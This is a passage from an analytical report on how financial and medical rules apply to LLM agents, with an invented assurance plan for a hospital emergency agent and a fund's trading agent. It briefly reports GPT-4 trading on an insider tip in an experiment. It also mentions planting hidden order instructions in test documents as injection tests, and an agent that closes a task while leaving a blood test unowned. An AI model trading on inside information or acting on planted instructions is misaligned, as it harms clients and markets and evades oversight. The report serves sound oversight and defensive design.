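
Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which means they must act in the client's best interest. In 2019, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained that this duty includes investigating an investment well enough to avoid giving advice based on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. An adviser whose agent overlooked the warehouse sale and recommended the manufacturer's shares could be in breach if a reasonable check would have found the note. Brokers have a similar duty when they make recommendations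 to retail customers.

The SEC also restricts how advisers advertise backtests, which it treats as hypothetical performance. An adviser must have procedures to ensure that the figures are relevant to the audience, and must explain their assumptions and limitations. The rule does not specifically require the adviser to disclose how many strategies it discarded, although leaving that out might make an advertisement misleading. In 2025, the SEC withdrew a broader proposal on conflicts of interest in software that steers investors' behaviour.

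### Limits on orders

The most concrete rules concern orders, and they apply whether a person, a conventional program or a language model produced them. Under the SEC's market-access rule, a broker must have automatic controls that reject orders before they reach an exchange if they would take a customer past a preset credit limit, or if their price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must generally control these limits itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The penalty against Knight was the SEC's first under this rule.

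The broker's limits protect the broker and the market more than they protect the client. Suppose a broker allows the $50 million fund from the earlier example to build positions of up to $20 million. If the fund's agent orders $25 million of shares instead of $2.5 million, the broker's software blocks the order, but it would let through a mistaken order for $5 million. The fund needs a tighter limit of its own to catch errors of that size.

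EU rules go further by covering the development of the trading system as well as its orders. A trading firm must do the following:

- test an algorithm before using it, and again after any substantial change, in an environment separate from the live market
- have someone whom senior management has designated authorise its release
- begin with limits on what it can trade and how much
- monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem
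- be able to cancel all of its unexecuted orders immediately
- review its systems and controls every year

Britain kept these rules when it left the EU. They would catch many of the failures that ruined Knight, but they fit an LLM agent less well. The tests mainly check whether an algorithm behaves as intended and avoids disorderly trading, not whether it has read a filing correctly. The supplier may also update the language model, and the rules are sensibly read as treating such an update as a substantial change that requires new tests. And cancelling orders does not undo trades that have already gone through.

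The rules apply to investment firms and members of exchanges. A fund that sends its orders through a broker may be covered only through the broker's controls.

The EU's AI Act adds little for agents that analyse markets or trade. Its high-risk list names only two financial uses: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The list concentrates on decisions that could deny a person something important, so the Act will require logging and human oversight for an agent that refuses someone a loan, but not for one whose trades could lose a pension fund's money.

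### Singapore and Hong Kong

Unlike the American agencies, the Monetary Authority of Singapore included agents from the start in the guidelines it proposed in November 2025. The guidelines would apply to all financial institutions. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI systems and rate them by their potential impact, their complexity and how heavily it relies on them. The controls would depend on the rating.

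Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission comes closest to regulating the research agent directly. Since November 2024, it has treated using a language model to give clients investment advice or research as high-risk. A firm has to validate the model, have a person check the facts before the output reaches a client, and test whether rewording a prompt changes the answer. The human check is reasonable, but the CORA experiment suggests it will miss many errors. Hong Kong also plans guidance on agentic AI.

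### Shared models and suppliers

All of these rules apply to firms individually. According to *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026), Mills concluded that this approach can't continue because firms' dependence on the same AI creates risks across the whole system.

International bodies had reached a similar view earlier. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, listed reliance on a few suppliers and more correlated trading among the main dangers of AI. Its October 2025 follow-up found that most authorities had only begun to monitor these dangers. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, also raised supplier concentration as a concern in a 2025 report.

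Some authorities now have powers over the suppliers themselves. Since 2025, the British Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as critical, which lets the Bank of England and the FCA oversee its services to the financial sector. EU supervisors named their first 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main product is a language model.

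Those powers are mainly about keeping services running. They would help if a model that many banks use went offline or suffered a cyberattack, but would do much less if the model worked normally and fifty funds' agents misread the same filing, because the supplier would have no outage to report. The Bank of England's research with the BIS on a simulated market may show how serious that danger is, but it imposes no duties.

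### How the rules apply to two agents

An American broker uses the first agent to write a report on the manufacturer. An analyst signs the report before the broker sends it to clients. A fund uses the second agent to trade up to $100,000 a day in shares from an approved list, without anyone approving the trades first.

| | Agent that writes research | Agent that trades within limits |
|---|---|---|
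| Evidence before use | No set test in the US; Hong Kong requires validation | Testing if EU or British trading rules apply; no general equivalent in the market-access rule |
| Who answers for it | The analyst who signs, and the broker | The fund's manager, and the broker for its own controls |
| Duty to clients | Reliable facts, and a reasonable basis for any price target | The adviser's duty of care and loyalty |
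| Control during use | A person reads the report | Software rejects some orders; EU rules also require monitoring and a way to cancel orders |
| What no rule sets | How many errors the reader must catch | How good the agent's decisions must be |

A 2003 SEC regulation requires a research analyst to certify that her report accurately reflects her personal views. FINRA's rules also require the broker to base its facts on reliable information and to explain in the report how it reached any price target. An analyst who signed a valuation she had never thought about would be taking a serious risk.

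But the certificate is more about whether she believes the report than whether she checked it carefully. She could read the draft, honestly agree that the company is worth $1,000 million, and sign without knowing about the warehouse. No rule requires the broker to find out how often its analysts miss such errors. If the fund had written the same report for its own use, the rules on published research would not apply, but the adviser's duty to its clients would.

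The trading agent faces tighter controls, but they mostly concern the size and handling of its orders. The fund sets the agent's daily limit. At $100,000 a day, the agent could trade about $25 million in a year, half the value of the fund, without exceeding that limit. It could lose money slowly through all of those trades, and the order checks would not detect the losses.

Existing law also forbids both agents' firms from trading on inside information. In the United States, liability usually depends on what the trader knew, and the law is unsettled on how that applies when only an agent has read the tip. This matters in practice because GPT-4 usually traded on such a tip in the experiment by Scheurer and colleagues.

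### Are the existing rules enough?

Mills thinks existing financial rules are largely adequate for AI for now. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* quotes his finding that "the overall regulatory framework remains sound", with no separate rulebook for AI. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that American bank examiners already have usable tools.

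There is a strong case for relying on general rules. A rule about trading orders or honest advice covers a new technology as soon as it appears, while a rule written for the chatbots of 2023 would already be out of date. Supervisors have also used their general powers effectively. The SEC punished both false claims about AI and Two Sigma's weak control of its trading models without an AI-specific law.

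Critics mainly complain that principles leave firms unsure what regulators expect. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the American agencies have left bankers to work out the risks of agents for themselves. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from those agencies.

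Supervisors must also be willing to use their powers. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee objects that recent policies make it harder for examiners to criticise banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). Her concern weakens Harker's argument, since a good tool is of little use to an examiner who can't act on its findings. However, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine bank inspections by June (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026), and *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that regulators were increasing their scrutiny in October.

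The existing rules seem adequate for oversized or repeated orders, provided that funds set tighter limits than their brokers do. The rules are weaker on human review, but fixing that may not require new laws. A regulator could use its existing powers to ask a broker what share of planted errors its analysts catch, and treat the lack of an answer as a failure by the broker to supervise.

The larger gap is in the oversight of models that several firms share, because no firm can see what its competitors' agents will do. Only an authority with access to many firms can find out which models they use and whether those models make the same mistakes. It could start by having the largest funds run their agents on the same set of invented filings, some of which disclose a warehouse sale only in the notes, and then compare the trades the agents propose.

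## An assurance plan for two example systems

Current rules leave many details to the hospital or fund, such as how many errors its reviewers must catch. An assurance plan must specify these details. The two systems below are invented, and their thresholds are examples, not established standards.

The emergency agent works in a hospital that sees 10,000 adults with abdominal pain a year. It reads each patient's record and drafts a list of likely diagnoses and a set of test orders, which take effect only when a doctor signs them. The investment agent works for a $50 million fund. It writes research reports for the fund's managers and can trade up to $100,000 of shares a day without human approval.

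### Building a safety case

Both organisations would present their evidence as a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry adopted this method in 1965 after a fire at Windscale, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Regulators set the goals, and plant operators had to argue that their plants met them. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* contrasts this with compliance, which assumes that a technology is safe if it follows certain technical standards.

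A safety case consists of claims, an argument for each claim, and evidence to support each argument. It should also record the remaining doubts. Here is one claim for each system.

| | Emergency agent | Investment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Patients with a blocked artery get a scan at least as soon as they did before | The agent's own trades can't lose more than $1 million |
| Argument | The agent nearly always drafts the scan, and doctors usually add it when the agent leaves it out | The agent trades from a separate account that holds $1 million, and it can't borrow or sell borrowed shares |
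| Evidence | Tests on past cases, catch rates for missing scans, and scan times in use | The broker's settings, and failed attempts to break them in a test account |
| Doubts | The record may be wrong, and tired doctors may catch less at night | Someone may change the settings or add money |

The fund's claim is much easier to support because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. Habli and colleagues similarly argue that a monitor restricting an AI component's output in an aircraft can reduce what engineers have to prove about the AI itself. But the account protects only the $1 million inside it. The fund's managers may invest the other $49 million partly based on the agent's research, so a misread filing could cost more than a bad trade.

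The medical claim needs evidence about specific dangers. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) shows how to collect it for software that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. The researchers defined four hazards, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure, and counted how often each occurred in intensive-care records. Doctors made a hazardous decision at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records. The software recommended one at 20,079 points, and at 18,929 after the researchers retrained it with penalties for those decisions.

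Festor and colleagues listed a doubt beside each hazard, including the lack of an agreed threshold for low blood pressure. The 12% improvement over the doctors is encouraging but preliminary, because it comes from the training data and the doctors may have had good reasons for their decisions that aren't in the records.

Safety cases can also become mere paperwork, as a review of the 2006 loss of a British military aircraft found. A hospital can reduce this risk by stating, for each claim in its safety case, what result would make it stop using the agent. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation.

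The document also needs an owner. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, assign ownership to the health system, because supervision and rescue depend on local arrangements, while the developer supplies evidence about each version of the model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as lasting from the start of development until the system is decommissioned, so the work continues after launch.

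### Stated uses and reasons to stop

The emergency agent is for adults with abdominal pain who are stable enough to wait for a doctor and aren't pregnant. It can't draft prescriptions, cancel tests or send patients home. The investment agent covers 60 large companies on an approved list. It can't trade in the hour after a company announces results, when prices move fastest.

The hospital's clinical safety officer and the fund's head of risk decide whether each project moves to its next stage. Neither should report to the person who bought the agent. Any doctor, nurse or fund manager can pause the agent, but only the safety officer or head of risk can restart it.

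| Stage | The hospital stops and investigates if | The fund stops and investigates if |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on past data | The agent misses more blocked arteries than doctors given the same records | The agent receives a fact from after the simulated decision, or gets any of 3,000 figures wrong |
| Shadow running | A draft contains another patient's data, or more than 5% arrive too late to use | The order software fails to block a forbidden order |
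| Supervised pilot | A doctor signs a draft that leaves out an urgent test | A manager releases an order based on a wrong figure |
| Comparison | Serious harm is clearly more common with the agent | Reports contain more factual errors with the agent |
| Expansion | Doctors catch fewer than 80% of planted errors | Managers catch fewer than 80% of planted errors, or the account loses $100,000 |

### Tests on past data

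The hospital starts with 1,000 recent cases and adds every confirmed blocked artery from the past three years, about 300 at the invented rate of ten per 1,000 patients. The agent sees only what staff had recorded before they ordered the first test, which limits the help it gets from hindsight. Patients whose blocked artery nobody diagnosed will still be missing from the evaluation.

Marking the drafts is hard because clinicians disagree about what counts as an error. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten clinicians judged the same 50 decisions. Their agreement was 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If a hospital relied on one doctor's opinion, its measured error rate could be very different with another doctor.

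An expert panel can write down in advance what counts as acceptable. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 20 senior physicians did this for 40 unpublished cases without seeing any AI output. They wrote 240 rules, 101 of which accepted an option only under stated conditions, and recorded reasonable disagreements. The emergency panel could likewise list which tests each patient must, may and should not have. A panel of analysts could accept either treatment of a restructuring charge, provided the report explains the choice.

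The hospital also needs to know whether the agent and its doctors tend to be wrong about the same patients, because if they do, the agent will help less as a second reader than its accuracy suggests. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes having doctors and the model work through the same cases separately. In its invented example of 1,000 cases, the doctors are wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases, but in the example both are wrong in 15.

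The proposal is to reject a model if the overlap in errors is more than 1.2 times what would be expected if the errors were independent. That rule isn't practical for a single hospital. By the proposal's calculation, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A smaller audit is still useful for finding which diseases both members of the pair tend to miss.

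The fund replays filings, news and prices at the minute each became public, using only periods after the model's training ended. It plants some future information to check that the replay blocks it, and logs every strategy tried. Some of the test documents also contain hidden instructions to place an order. The fund doesn't use backtested profit as grounds for approving the agent.

### Shadow running

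*The silent trial* shows why good results on past data are not enough. Researchers built a model to predict a type of kidney obstruction in infants. On past data, it scored 0.90 for separating affected infants from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When they ran it on new patients without showing doctors the results, the score fell to 0.50. The patients' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had all changed. After the team dealt with these problems, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent-trial data.

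The emergency agent runs in shadow mode for three months on about 2,500 patients. The hospital measures how often the agent receives an incomplete record, how long each draft takes, and which urgent tests it leaves out. Doctors spend ten minutes checking each draft, or about 420 hours in total.

The hospital must decide beforehand what to do if a hidden draft suggests a blocked artery that the treating doctor hasn't considered. A doctor outside the department should read such drafts immediately and call the treating doctor if the suggestion is plausible, because saving a patient's life matters more than keeping the data clean. The draft will then no longer be hidden for a few patients, and the hospital can report their results separately.

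Shadow running can't show what the agent would have done with the result of a test that nobody ordered, so it mainly evaluates the first draft. It also has no standard method, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review found huge variation in how researchers run these trials. The results can still be used directly in a safety case, as they were for the chest X-ray software in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.

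The investment agent spends the same three months making simulated trades at live prices. The fund records the price it could actually have got for each order. Three months is long enough to find duplicate orders and late data, but far too short to tell whether the agent is skilled at investing.

### The supervised pilot

The agent's drafts first affect patients during a pilot. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, compare this stage with early drug trials, which check safety before a large trial measures benefit. Their guideline, DECIDE-AI, lists 27 items that researchers should report, including the intended use, errors and how people work with the system. A control group is optional, and researchers may improve the software during the pilot if they do so safely and report each change.

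DECIDE-AI is a minimum standard for reporting, so a badly designed pilot could still meet it in full. It also covers only systems that support human decisions. It suits the emergency agent well, and the fund could use most of it for its research reports.

Live supervision could follow the design of Google's AMIE study in Boston, where a physician watched every chat. Brodeur and colleagues listed in advance the reasons for stopping a chat, including a request from the patient, and trained the supervisors to apply them. The supervisor, who was never the patient's treating doctor, corrected any errors with the patient as soon as the chat ended.

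The emergency pilot covers 200 patients on weekday shifts. Before seeing the agent's draft, the treating doctor writes down the diagnoses she considers likely and the tests she considers urgent. A second senior doctor watches and can add a test or stop an order. The hospital would expect only about two of the 200 patients to have a blocked artery, so the pilot can reveal workflow problems but provides almost no evidence of how often the agent misses this condition.

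In the fund's pilot, the agent proposes up to $10,000 of trades a day and a manager releases each one. A British fund could also seek help from the live-testing programme that the FCA (2025) runs with Advai, a company that tests AI systems. A second group of firms began testing in April 2026, and the FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in early 2027.

### Measuring human oversight

Oversight can fail even when everyone follows the procedure. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that a badly designed system can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A hospital or fund should therefore measure its oversight as carefully as it measures the agent.

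| | Emergency agent | Investment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | No more than five drafts an hour for each doctor | No more than four reports a day for each manager |
| Time per case | The share of drafts that doctors sign in under a minute | The share of reports that managers approve without opening the filing |
| Planted errors | One draft in 100, mostly with a missing test | One report in 20, mostly with an overlooked note |
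| Authority to refuse | How often doctors reject drafts, and whether anyone pressures them to accept | How often managers reject reports, and whether anyone pressures them to accept |
| Log | What the agent read, what it drafted and what the doctor changed | Every document, order and stated reason |
| Shutdown drill | Staff switch the agent off during a shift, four times a year | Staff cancel its orders and check its holdings, four times a year |

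Clinicians disagree about what counts as an error, but planted errors largely avoid this problem because the hospital knows exactly what it changed. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends a similar procedure for checking scientific work. The reviewer first establishes the answer independently, then examines a version with one known change. The organisers record the time and what information the reviewer had.

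Planting an error in one of every 100 drafts would give the emergency department about 100 planted errors a year. If doctors catch 80 of them, the true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. In a department of 30 doctors, each would see only three or four a year, too few to judge any individual. The hospital should use the results to improve the system rather than to discipline doctors, since doctors who fear punishment will look for the planted errors and may pay less attention to real ones.

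The 80% target is ambitious because the doctors in the experiments caught only about a third of wrong advice. If the department can't reach it, the hospital can reduce the workload or show the evidence more clearly. If that isn't enough, it must narrow the agent's use or find an agent that makes fewer errors.

The department sees about 27 of these patients a day. If a proper check takes eight minutes, the checks take a manageable 3.6 hours a day, but six patients arriving in the same hour need 48 minutes of one doctor's time. When the queue reaches the limit of five drafts, the agent stops drafting and the doctors work as they did before. Liu and Liu likewise recommend reducing what the agent does, or adding supervisors, when there is too much to review. Hiding some of the warnings would make the workload look smaller but would not make anyone safer.

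The limits must be in software that the agent can't change. The log must also list unfinished tasks. Liu and Liu describe an agent that postpones a blood test for a patient on a blood thinner, keeps the dose the same and closes the task. Each step seems reasonable, but together they leave nobody responsible for the test. Every test that the emergency agent drafts therefore needs a named doctor to read the result by a set deadline, even if the patient has gone home.

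A shutdown drill should test what happens after someone stops the agent. In the hospital, a doctor who receives an alert must then take over each unfinished case, confirm that she understands it and accept responsibility for it. In the fund, someone must also decide whether to keep or sell the shares the agent has already bought. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's paper treats recovery as complete only when a firm can trust its data and transaction records again, so the fund should compare its holdings with the broker's records before restarting the agent.

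### Comparing outcomes

Few medical AI products reach this stage. According to HealthDay (2026), a study found that only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

One hospital sees too few blocked arteries for a useful trial, so several hospitals would run one together. A few hospitals, chosen at random, would start using the agent each month, and researchers would compare them with the hospitals that haven't started yet. The main measure would be how many patients die, need emergency surgery or enter intensive care within 14 days because of a condition the first visit missed. Reviewers would judge each case without knowing whether the agent was in use. The trial would also count unnecessary scans and measure waiting times for everyone in the department, because extra tests can delay other patients.

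An independent committee reviews the results every three months and can stop the trial. If outcomes are no better with the agent, the hospitals might still keep it to save time, but only if the trial was large enough to rule out a meaningful increase in harm.

The fund can run a smaller experiment on its research. Analysts write reports with the agent for 30 of the fund's 60 companies, chosen at random, and cover the other 30 without it. A checker who doesn't know which reports were written with the agent counts the factual errors, and the fund later compares the forecasts with the companies' results.

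Trading doesn't need random assignment, because the fund can see how a share performed whether or not it bought the share. The fund compares the agent's account with an index fund and with a simple trading rule, after costs. A year of good returns would not justify a higher limit, since proving skill could take decades. If the agent shows no advantage after three years, the fund should close the account and perhaps keep the research reports.

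### Expansion and changes to the model

The hospital then expands one step at a time, for example by adding night shifts before another site. Doctors still write their own answer first when a patient is over 65 or has severe pain, because a missed diagnosis is more dangerous in those cases. The fund raises the daily limit from $10,000 to $100,000 in three steps.

When the supplier provides a new model, the agent repeats the tests on past data, including every failure found so far and some new cases that the supplier has never seen. The new version then runs in shadow for at least two weeks while the old one stays in use. New instructions, tools or reference documents can also change what the agent does, so they trigger the tests on past data as well. The hospital's contract with the supplier has to allow time for this testing.

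Performance can also drift even when the model stays the same. Patients and record systems change, and doctors may become less careful as they get used to the agent. The hospital follows up everyone admitted within a week of an earlier visit, and checks each month whether the agent and the doctors are starting to miss the same conditions. The fund checks a random sample of figures against the filings.

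Staff report near misses as well as harm, and the safety officer tells the supplier and other users when the cause may be in the model. Once a year, an outside auditor chooses 50 cases from the logs and tries to reconstruct each decision. The auditor also checks that past warnings led to changes. There is little research to guide this work. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of clinical AI in use, found limited direct evidence about how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models.

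### Matching the demands to the risk

One objection is that the plan takes too long. Two months of tests on past data, three of shadow running, three for the pilot and 18 for the trial add up to more than two years. In that time, the supplier may release several better models, and patients who could have benefited from the system will go without it.

The hospitals can avoid some of the delay. Once a hospital has built its tests on past data, repeating them can take only days, and a new model can run in shadow while the current one is in the trial. Vasey and colleagues note that changes to a system during a comparative trial are questionable unless the protocol allows for them, so the hospitals should write their rules for updates before the trial starts. They can share the cost of the trial, but each hospital still needs its own shadow run and catch rate, because records and workloads differ.

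The demands should depend on how much the agent does before a person steps in, how badly an error could hurt someone, and whether anyone could undo it. For example, an agent might draft letters telling patients how to prepare for a routine ultrasound, and a clerk would check them. If a letter is wrong, a patient may eat breakfast when she shouldn't and have to rebook. For this agent, the hospital can skip the live second doctor, the randomised trial and most of the shadow running. It should still define the use, exclude patients for whom fasting is risky, test a few hundred letters, keep a log and retest when the model changes. This work might take two weeks.

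At the fund, an agent that only points out unusual items in a filing, with page numbers, needs no trading account or order limits. The fund still has to test how many items the agent misses, since a manager may stop reading the filing's notes herself.

The emergency agent needs most of the plan because a missed clot can kill within hours, but it doesn't need every safeguard proposed in the literature. Liu and Liu say their extra safeguards may add little for limited tasks that end with a clinician's review. Those safeguards matter more for an agent that manages a patient's blood thinner for months.

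If the hospital later wanted the agent to order blood tests without a signature, the existing evidence would provide much of the support needed, because a needless blood test does little harm. Letting the agent send patients home on its own would need a new trial, since no doctor would be there to notice a missing scan.
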